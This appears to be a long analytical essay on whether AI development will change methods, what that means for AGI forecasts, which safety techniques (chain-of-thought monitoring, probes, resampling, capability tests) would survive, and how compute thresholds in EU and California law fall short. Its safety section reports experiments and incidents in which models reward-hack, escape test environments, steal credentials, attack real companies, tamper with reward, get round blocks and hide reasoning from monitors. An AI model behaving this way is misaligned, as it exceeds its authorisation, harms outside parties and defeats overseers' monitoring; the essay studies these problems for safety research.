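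Other innovations give mixed support for this. RLHF took five years to get from a research paper to InstructGPT. It needed little computing of its own, but developers had few suitable models to apply it to before GPT-3. Mixture of experts was available for language models in 2017 but became standard in leading open models only around 2025. Chain of thought was the quickest, taking about two years from prompting experiments in 2022 to o1, and it was the one that developers could add to a large model they already had. A true replacement for pretraining could not build on an existing model in this way.

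Byrnes argues against confident predictions of a long delay, using language models as his example. He points out that in 2018 their method existed in only a paper or two, and the best AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, the method had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and systems built with it were solving new olympiad problems. Anyone in 2018 would have called that extremely unlikely, which is how the person Byrnes was answering described a new method going from conception to working AGI within seven years. Byrnes would start from even odds that it takes seven years or less. He thinks the comparison understates the possible speed, because researchers now have far more computing power, better software and many experts in running large training jobs.

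The other side answered that seven years of language models had produced great progress but not AGI, so the example doesn't show that seven years are enough. Much of the software and expertise may also be specific to deep learning. The answer depends on the starting point too, since backpropagation goes back to 1970 and deep learning's breakthrough came about four decades later.

Byrnes has the stronger argument, because he only needs to show that seven years is within the normal range. But both sides chose ideas that eventually succeeded. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, which attracted a lot of attention but never became a leading method. To estimate how fast a promising new idea will develop, we would have to include the many that failed.

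Testing could take longer than Alexander assumes. Small-scale tests can make a good method look bad if its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, or make a bad method look good, as MiniMax found with its hybrids. If a full-scale test took half a company's chips for three months, as Josh You estimated for OpenAI's next pretraining step, the company could run at most eight a year, and fewer if it also used its chips to serve customers.

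### If AI does the searching

AI systems could shorten both the search and the lag. Genewein and colleagues point out that training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by reassigning its existing chips. They add that these artificial researchers, however fast they think, would be slowed by having to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results.

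Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he expects paradigm changes soon after AI dramatically accelerates AI research. He thinks continual learning and data efficiency are the most plausible limits of today's method, but he isn't sure that automating research requires either. A company could pool the experience of thousands of deployed agents, which might make up for how slowly each one learns. Huge files of notes and regular updates to the weights might replace continual learning.

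If he is right, models built with today's method only have to be good enough to find the next one, so the current method's limits might not delay progress much, even if sceptics are right about them. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. They doubt that a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the concepts that later scientists developed. Today's models may likewise be poor at finding the next method if it needs a similarly new idea, but they may be very good at it if it needs a clever combination of published ideas and many experiments.

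### The dispute over biological anchors

Forecasters have argued about unknown methods before. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. She based the first estimate on "biological anchors", which are amounts of computation derived from biology. The lowest was the computation a brain performs in about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems in the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors fell between these two and assumed neural networks about as large as a brain.

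Cotra then projected cheaper chips, bigger budgets and gradually improving algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, she arrived at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the computing AGI needs depends on how it works, which nobody yet knew, and that we can't work out the amount from a brain's consumption any more than we can work out an aeroplane's fuel needs from how much a bird eats. He noted that Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI around 2010. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, though he gave few numbers. He accepted even odds on 2030 in a bet that he didn't mean entirely seriously.

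Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She didn't claim in her report that developers would build transformative AI in any particular way, or that its arrival date followed directly from her computing estimates. Other defenders added that AI designers borrow ideas from the brain, so the brain's computing requirements are at least a reasonable clue to what AI will need.

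Read this way, Cotra's calculation gives something closer to a latest date than a best guess. Developers could train a huge model by roughly known methods once they could afford it, and a better method would only bring the date forward. This holds only if known methods would succeed with enough computing. Otherwise, none of the calculation's dates is a limit. GPT-4 illustrates how little we can infer from the anchors alone about the computing AGI needs. By Byrnes's figures, OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the raw total for a human lifetime, and it was clearly not AGI. That doesn't contradict his much lower estimate for a brain-like method, because GPT-4 used a different method.

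Genewein and colleagues think predicting true paradigm shifts is "near impossible". They discuss four routes to superintelligence, and forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scaling. They warn that this is no reason to ignore new methods, but forecasters tend to model what they can measure.

### A model made of trends

The AI Futures Project shows how this works in practice. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August 2026 the group added a simple forecast based on coding uplift, U, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. It assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months:

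U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the present uplift (U₀) is 2, that U − 1 doubles every 5 months, and that uplift will be 20 at the milestone. U − 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. This date is sensitive to the present uplift. If the present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey, the date moves to autumn 2027. If it is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound from a METR study, the date moves to spring 2030.

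The group's full model combines this approach with two others, one that extends company revenue and one that extends METR's time horizon. All three give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. The group admits it may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views. All three approaches also assume that recent growth continues in some form, so they would probably all be wrong if today's method stalled. Their similar dates are therefore little reason to trust the forecast through a change of method.

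The model combines better methods and more hardware into a single quantity, effective compute, which grows smoothly, although AI can speed up that growth. It doesn't include a change of method as a separate event. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether to model new paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope", but left the question open. The August version does account for one delay, the time developers need to train a new model that benefits from a better algorithm.

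Kokotajlo's forecast depends heavily on the slope of the time-horizon trend. In December, he found that replacing an accelerating trend with a steady exponential, with his other estimates fixed, delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. His forecast also changes quickly with new results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

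The authors adjust the model's results by hand to account for what it leaves out. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. Brendan thinks the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is too confident and lowers it to 60 percent. These corrections are sensible, but a reader can't tell how much of Brendan's ten-point reduction is for a missing method and how much is for everything else that could go wrong. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out delays from regulation or voluntary pauses.

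### A forecast with two branches

A forecaster can make the missing event explicit by asking separately what happens if today's method is good enough and what happens if it isn't. Take the chance of AGI within T = 10 years. Let p be the chance that today's method, with additions, can reach AGI at all, and a the chance that it does so in time if it can. Otherwise AGI needs a successor. Lindy's formula gives the chance that one arrives early enough to leave a lag of L years before full use, and q is the chance that this successor supplies what was missing. Then

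P = p × a + (1 − p) × q × (T − L) / (t + T − L)

These numbers are only illustrative. With p = 0.5, a = 0.8, q = 0.5, L = 5 and t = 9 for the transformer, the first branch contributes 40 percent and the second about 9 percent, for a total of about 49 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| p, today's method can get there | 0.2 to 0.8 | 30% to 68% |
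| a, it gets there in time | 0.6 to 0.95 | 39% to 56% |
| q, the successor is the right one | 0.2 to 0.9 | 44% to 56% |
| t, age of what has to be replaced | 16 to 2 years | 46% to 58% |
| L, lag from invention to full use | 8 to 2 years | 45% to 52% |

The chance that today's method suffices moves the result most, by 38 points, while the lag moves it by only 7. If the lag is two years and AI doubles the speed of the search, the total rises to 56 percent. The lag matters more over a shorter period. If it is five years, a method that nobody has invented yet can't contribute to a forecast for 2030.

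Alexander's advice to extend the current trend amounts to a much simpler model, in which a successor starts where the old method stopped and continues at the same rate. Both branches then have the same chance of success, so the total is 80 percent whatever the value of p. Most of the difference between 80 and 49 percent comes from assuming that a suitable successor will be ready when developers need it. His Lindy calculation doesn't support that assumption, because it estimates when an invention as important as the transformer will arrive, and such an invention could still lack what AGI requires.

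The inputs to a forecast also affect one another. If today's method fell short of AGI, companies would search harder for a new one, which would shorten the wait, and today's method might still speed up the research. But the failure might also mean that the missing idea is difficult to find.

Someone who shares Byrnes's doubts about language models would set p much lower. At p = 0.1 the total is 24 percent, and the details of the second branch matter far more. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the total from 14 to 37 percent. The total is 19 percent if the new method replaces deep learning as a whole, and 40 percent if it replaces only a two-year-old training recipe. A sceptic's forecast therefore depends on what exactly is missing, and LeCun, Marcus, Sutton and Byrnes disagree about that.

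## Which safety techniques outlast a change of method

Safety researchers want techniques that will work on the most dangerous future systems, but they can only develop and test them on existing ones. If developers change methods in the meantime, some of that work may be wasted.

The computer scientist Jon Gauthier made this argument in 2018 by comparing AI with city transport. In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then trams and cars replaced the horses. This ended the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which engineers of the horse era could not have foreseen.

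Gauthier concluded that a safety problem can disappear along with the method that caused it. A problem can also survive while its solutions become useless. Cars run people over, as runaway horses did, but the stop lights and airbags that now save lives look nothing like the remedies for runaway horses. He listed features of machine learning that he expected to be mostly obsolete within decades, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, learning by gradient descent, and giving systems separate tasks with defined objectives. Eight years later, developers still build frontier models in these three ways.

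Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper on training from human preferences, argued in 2016 that existing methods deserved most of the attention. He called AGI "prosaic" if building it takes no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 percent. He also expected a less prosaic AGI to use many of the same techniques.

Christiano answers the worry about wasted work partly with arithmetic. If the most likely of several possible methods has probability p, researchers who prepare for it now have a chance p of preparing for the right one, so knowing the right method in advance would multiply their efficiency by at most 1/p. If p is a quarter, that is a factor of four, a real loss but hardly a reason to wait. Christiano also guessed that an hour of work is worth about ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is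 if AI arrives later. On that guess, a 10 percent chance of early arrival counts for slightly more than a 90 percent chance of late arrival (0.1 × 10 against 0.9 × 1), and AGI is more likely to be built with familiar methods if it arrives early.

Both could be right, since Christiano was deciding where to put effort and Gauthier was asking how much of it would last.

### Why the next method might be harder to align

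Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like successor to language models and thinks the change will make safety much harder. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he accepts that today's language models are mostly as nice as they seem, and he credits pretraining. A model that learns to predict human text also learns to behave as people do in that text, and people who act kindly are rarely hiding a plan to betray somebody.

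He contrasts this with learning from observation alone. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they already want some. A system that learned about people this way could understand their wishes perfectly without caring about them.

Byrnes divides a model's possible behaviour into kindness that stays kind, kindness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares after pretraining are 57, 3 and 40 percent. RLHF removes the incoherent and grumpy behaviour because raters dislike it, but raters can't tell real kindness from the treacherous kind. The shares of those two become 95 and 5 percent, which is still a ratio of 19 to 1. RLVR then rewards success by whatever means work, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share.

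A brain-like system wouldn't imitate text, so it wouldn't start with a favourable ratio. Its aims would come from a reward function written by programmers, and it would pursue what the code literally rewards. Byrnes argues that using a reward model trained on human judgements, as in RLHF, wouldn't solve this problem. He says RLHF works because developers apply it gently and penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. A system that has to learn everything from reward would need much stronger training, which would exploit every mistake in the reward model.

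He isn't entirely pessimistic, because programmers would choose the system's basic drives directly. He guesses that the drives behind human compassion and respect for norms amount to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

The argument assumes that the replacement does not use human text. If continual learning is added to pretrained models, as Genewein and colleagues expect, imitation remains part of training. But Byrnes's warning about reinforcement learning also applies to language models, and we can compare it with what happened when developers scaled up reinforcement learning in those models.

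### Training on preferences

Developers adopted RLHF to improve chat responses. It relies on the assumptions that a person can read and judge a response, and that a model that behaves well in conversation will behave well elsewhere. Both assumptions are weaker in agent training, because a program checks the final result and no rater reads most of the steps that led to it.

The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding model might end its program with a success signal before the tests run. The safety question is whether such a model merely becomes a worse programmer or starts to misbehave in general.

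Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to hack the company's own coding environments then did badly on unrelated tests of alignment. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's training or its models' weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In others, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that mentioned the hacks. The models then practised on programming problems where the hacks worked.

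All four models learned to hack when the prompt described how, and two also did so after training on the documents alone. Misalignment beyond hacking was uneven. The highest rate of misaligned behaviour in these two settings, averaged over six tests, was 12.8 percent, and most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. The largest model's misalignment hardly changed when it learned to hack from the prompt. When the team accidentally combined the prompt with the documents, that model became significantly less misaligned.

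A later Anthropic experiment, at a much larger scale, produced a clearer effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus series on 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in their simulated cybersecurity tests. Afterwards, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' simulated systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

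The same model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the team found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary tests of behaviour would therefore have revealed little of the problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a much simpler case of good behaviour with the wrong cause. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

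Anthropic normally tries to remove hackable environments, so this experiment shows what could happen without that effort. But in July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later examined four incidents in which its own models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It found that the models were repeatedly reckless in pursuing the task and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

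Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. It found that such reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest version of Byrnes's prediction. It also found that adding more alignment tasks to that stage reduced biased reasoning in a test the model hadn't trained on.

Developers have thus repaired preference training mainly by pursuing its aims in the newer training stage. Qi and colleagues recommend searching environments for exploitable flaws, monitoring training runs, and inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed there, so that using it doesn't teach the model to break rules in general. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data mix and the grading in reinforcement learning. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for Astra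 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Situation | Sol | Astra | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command | 5% | 0% | Attempts to get round the block |
| An access limit or warning stands in the way | 64% | 19% | Attempts to get round it |
| A forbidden target is easier to attack than the assigned one | 55.4% | 0% | Substantial attacks on the forbidden target |
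| 54,218 past coding tasks, simulated again | 0.135% | 0.063% | Serious flags, based on the chain of thought |

These results suggest that a model doesn't have to get steadily worse with more reinforcement learning if developers also reward restraint. But Astra often recognises tests, which makes the results less convincing. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence in either direction.

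The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra could still seriously misbehave when the rules were incomplete. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

### Reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring became useful because of a change of method. Reasoning models produce a great deal of written reasoning, far more than earlier chat models did, and a second model can scan it for signs of deception or sabotage.

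A transformer's chain of thought is informative partly because the model needs the written steps for long calculations. In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper described the opportunity to monitor this text as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted when Astra came out.

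That October, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warned that changes in either training or architecture could end the opportunity to monitor models through their chains of thought. They proposed tracking legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They had a language model grade chains of thought on both, and several frontier models did well. Their method tests how models reason by default, so they recommend separate tests for models that try to avoid detection.

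Good scores aren't enough to justify relying on chain-of-thought monitoring for safety. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers would have to establish that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. The most capable systems would also have to keep resembling language models with readable reasoning, possibly with help from another model that translates their internal steps into text.

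Latent reasoning threatens that readability. A looped transformer, for example, produces no text between passes through its layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which this design matched ordinary transformers with 50 to 90 percent less computing, so developers have an obvious commercial reason to use it.

When the technology publication The Information reported that Astra partly uses this design, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable, which comes close to confirming the report. Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the 41 authors, urged Pachocki to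 lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that the model's monitorability had fallen. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

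The change was quick. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that 13 reasoning models mostly failed to follow even simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*).

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning and correlated with how much the model can do without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold in length. This makes it much harder to show that a model can't do serious damage without a chain of thought.

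Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation, and the architecture may still matter indirectly. A network with more depth per token, whether from loops or extra layers, can do more computation before it writes anything. But if OpenAI is right, a familiar architecture offers less protection than many people assumed, because further training can make the chain of thought less informative even if the architecture stays the same.

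In a small example of this, Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for drifting too far from its starting version, a standard precaution in RLHF. The model still learned to hack but wrote as though it were solving the problem properly. Without the penalty, it tended to mention the hack, but it also misbehaved more on other tests, so developers can't fix this simply by dropping the penalty.

A model's reasoning can mislead even when it is legible. Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. After more experiments, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Some of its new monitors would also have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's account of its situation.

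Developers can also monitor a model's actions. OpenAI found that a monitor would notice many kinds of severe misbehaviour from the actions alone. Actions reveal much less about whether a model is underperforming on purpose, since deliberately poor work can look exactly like a genuine failure. OpenAI therefore gives its monitors both the actions and the chain of thought, and runs them whenever Astra uses tools.

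Astra's less informative reasoning also weakens one of OpenAI's results showing that the model is safer. The company counted serious flags in the simulated coding tasks by judging the chain of thought, so part of the reduction could come from Astra writing less that looks suspicious. The other three results in the table don't have this problem because they count what the model tried to do.

### Looking inside the network

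If the written reasoning becomes less useful, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network with a probe, a simple interpretability tool. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, h. Researchers collect examples labeled for some property, such as whether a statement is true, and fit w and b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the label. A probe requires access to h and good examples, but it doesn't require the model to use attention or a chain of thought.

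A 2024 study suggests that probes could survive a change of architecture. Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose of the non-profit EleutherAI tried three methods designed for transformers on recurrent models, including Mamba. They steered a model's output by adding a vector to its internal numbers, read its developing prediction at intermediate layers, and tried to recover correct answers from models trained to give false ones under certain conditions. The methods mostly worked, and the team could improve some of them by using the recurrent models' compressed memory.

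Other tools depend more on the transformer's design. For example, researchers can trace which earlier words a transformer attends to, but a purely recurrent layer has nothing comparable to trace. Adapting to looped transformers should be easier because their layers are ordinary. Still, a probe fitted to the first pass through a layer might not work on the third, so researchers may need examples for each pass.

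A tool can run on a new model without giving a useful answer. Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5, a reasoning model that had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, by analysing its internal numbers. The results only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.

Anthropic learned more from resampling, in which its researchers restarted the model at chosen points in the record of the incident, edited the evidence available to it, and observed whether its actions changed. Clearer evidence that the internet connection was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had known that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,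 the model went ahead much less often.

Resampling depends very little on the architecture. Researchers need to be able to restore an earlier state of the system and rerun it, but they don't have to know what its internal numbers mean. Its drawback as a safety technique is that it explains an incident only after someone has noticed it.

Researchers still have good reason to improve interpretability. Qi and colleagues found their deliberately corrupted model so hard to detect from its ordinary behaviour that they expect auditors to need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. OpenAI is also studying monitors that use a model's internal activity, but says it is really uncertain whether its efforts will preserve monitorability as models improve.

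### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests seem to depend least on the method, because a maths problem has the same answer whatever kind of system attempts it. But a model's score now also depends on how long a reasoning model is allowed to think and on an agent's harness, or scaffolding.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how large the effect can be. It places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. No frontier model scored above 1 percent at its release. On 3 September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

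The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous needs the higher score. To rule out a capability, an evaluator has to show that the model's score stays below some limit with every harness and every amount of computing a user could afford. A real test covers only a few of these combinations, so its best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who had only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra was still well short of the maximum.

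Evaluators can correct for some of these effects. Longer answers can earn more points on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. Evaluators can't make a similar adjustment for a better harness that nobody has built yet.

Another problem with tests of how a model tends to behave is that they have to resemble real use. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the risk of the cybersecurity incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that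 the environment was simulated, so it remains unclear what they would do on the real internet.

### What made a technique last

The most durable techniques assume little about how a model works. Action monitoring needs a record of what the system does, and capability tests need tasks with results that someone can check. Researchers could keep both when chat models gave way to reasoning agents, although they had to choose new harnesses and write new tests. Probes also carried over, because neural networks of every kind so far represent information as lists of numbers.

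Preference training lasted in part. The general idea of rewarding behaviour that people approve of carried over, but having raters judge short responses was specific to how chat models were trained. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on much narrower conditions, because it works only if the model needs to write out its steps and training leaves those steps informative. Either condition could fail even if developers kept using transformers.

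Gauthier usefully distinguishes problems from solutions, but he was too ready to expect the problems to change. He doubted that specifying rewards for powerful systems would still matter after a change of paradigm. Yet long before chatbots, a program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing, and developers are still fighting reward hacking in agents. The problem has lasted longer than the solutions, which supports Christiano's advice to work on existing methods. Researchers who study today's agents are learning about a problem that a successor trained by reinforcement learning would probably share.

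All these techniques assume that developers deploy a model with the same weights they audited, which has been true of every frontier model so far. The audit results therefore describe the system that people use. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing after the audit. A probe that worked in January might fail by June, and the results of a capability test may no longer describe the deployed system.

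Byrnes sees the same difficulty in using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Suppose a strong system has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. Its supervisor can't judge a single decision without learning most of what the strong system has learned, so checking one decision in a thousand takes almost as much work as checking them all. The supervisor's aims might also change as it learns.

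This objection applies less to actions that are plainly harmful without any context, such as breaking into another company's systems. Developers could also save copies of a changing model and repeat their tests on each one. Whether that would be enough depends on how fast the model changes and how long the tests take. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and it gave the short period as one reason its results provide little evidence about the model's alignment.

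## Rules that assume one way of training

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models should be audited for danger.

This was a sensible choice while pretraining dominated. Scaling laws roughly linked training compute to capability, and a large run needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders could track. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so the rules didn't burden small firms or ordinary users. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that US export controls on advanced chips rest on the same assumption.

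Developers can also work out the number in advance. For ordinary large transformers, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Developers plan both figures before training starts, so the EU can require them to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

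### What the thresholds count

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A developer can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

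The Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and its preamble gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't among them, although another passage of the preamble, quoted by Open Future (2025), lists it as a way of training such models. Under the guidelines, developers should count all computing that directly contributes to changing the weights, which largely settles whether reinforcement learning counts. They should also count the computing used to generate private training data, including samples they throw away. By that logic, failed attempts in reinforcement learning would count too. Developers can leave out the training of reward models, safety testing and research experiments. In distillation, they can also leave out the training of the larger model, which is a generous exception given how common the technique is.

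California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used the same number. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike the EU, California has no procedure for covering a dangerous model below the threshold.

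Neither law counts the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions.

### A model that stays below the line

Some made-up but plausible numbers show how much this omission can matter. Suppose a developer pretrains a transformer with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning adds 20 percent, for a total of about 8.6 × 10²⁴. The developer then lets the model write 30,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000.

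Ord used the rule of thumb that a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth about a hundredfold increase in pretraining. By that rule, thirty times more thinking is worth roughly ten times more pretraining (30^(2/3) ≈ 10).

| Stage | Computing that counts in the EU | Performs like a model pretrained with |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| After reinforcement learning, short answers | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | Somewhat more |
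| With answers 30 times longer | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | About 7 × 10²⁵ |
| With 1,000 times more thinking | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | About 7 × 10²⁶ |

On problems where longer thinking helps, the model in the third row performs like one well above the EU's threshold, and in the fourth row it performs like one above California's as well. Its legal classification has not changed since training ended. The rule of thumb is rough and probably fails at the extremes, so the last row is the least reliable.

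The example also shows that reinforcement learning isn't the main gap. If the developer had used 39 percent as much computing for it as for pretraining, the total would have passed 10²⁵. The threshold therefore still works when developers move their training budget between stages. It is inexact, though, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a model reported at 8.6 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

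### The pretraining frontier

Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave this warning in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. He defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest general capability that companies can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If the leading companies get stuck there, he argues, their rivals will catch up. The leaders will need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips will become easier to get and more companies will reach the same level. Each may then try a different way of going further. Regulators who used to follow a handful of companies would have to follow many, and would know less about what to expect from each.

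He also considers the opposite outcome, in which a new kind of scaling, such as longer thinking, restores the advantage of the richest companies. So far the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek and Cursor caught up in some areas without the largest pretraining runs, but the leading companies have kept buying enormous numbers of chips.

Caputo's most ambitious proposal is to count all the computing used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose use of a model passed some threshold above the computing used to train it, unless the customer was authorised or trusted. He admits that this would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, and that dangerous use might not require unusual amounts of computing. The example above suggests that the second problem is serious, since one 30,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, around a billionth of what the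 model's training took. Someone planning a cyberattack might therefore stay far below the reporting threshold, while a popular app could pass it by answering homework questions.

His other proposals depend less on computing. Developers who train on especially sensitive data, such as biological data, could face stricter tests, though synthetic data may make it easier to do without such material. He mostly rejects controls on new algorithms, because ideas spread quickly and such controls would invite abuse. He is more confident about giving regulators the staff and automated tests to examine many models, and about having them watch for new sources of progress rather than monitor every company. That seems the best investment if the next method is unknown, because trained staff can learn about it when it arrives.

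Caputo doubted that the EU's wording could cover reasoning models without being stretched "quite far". Five months later, the Commission's guidelines interpreted it broadly enough to include the training of these models, but not the computation they use while answering.

### Revenue, capability and the whole company

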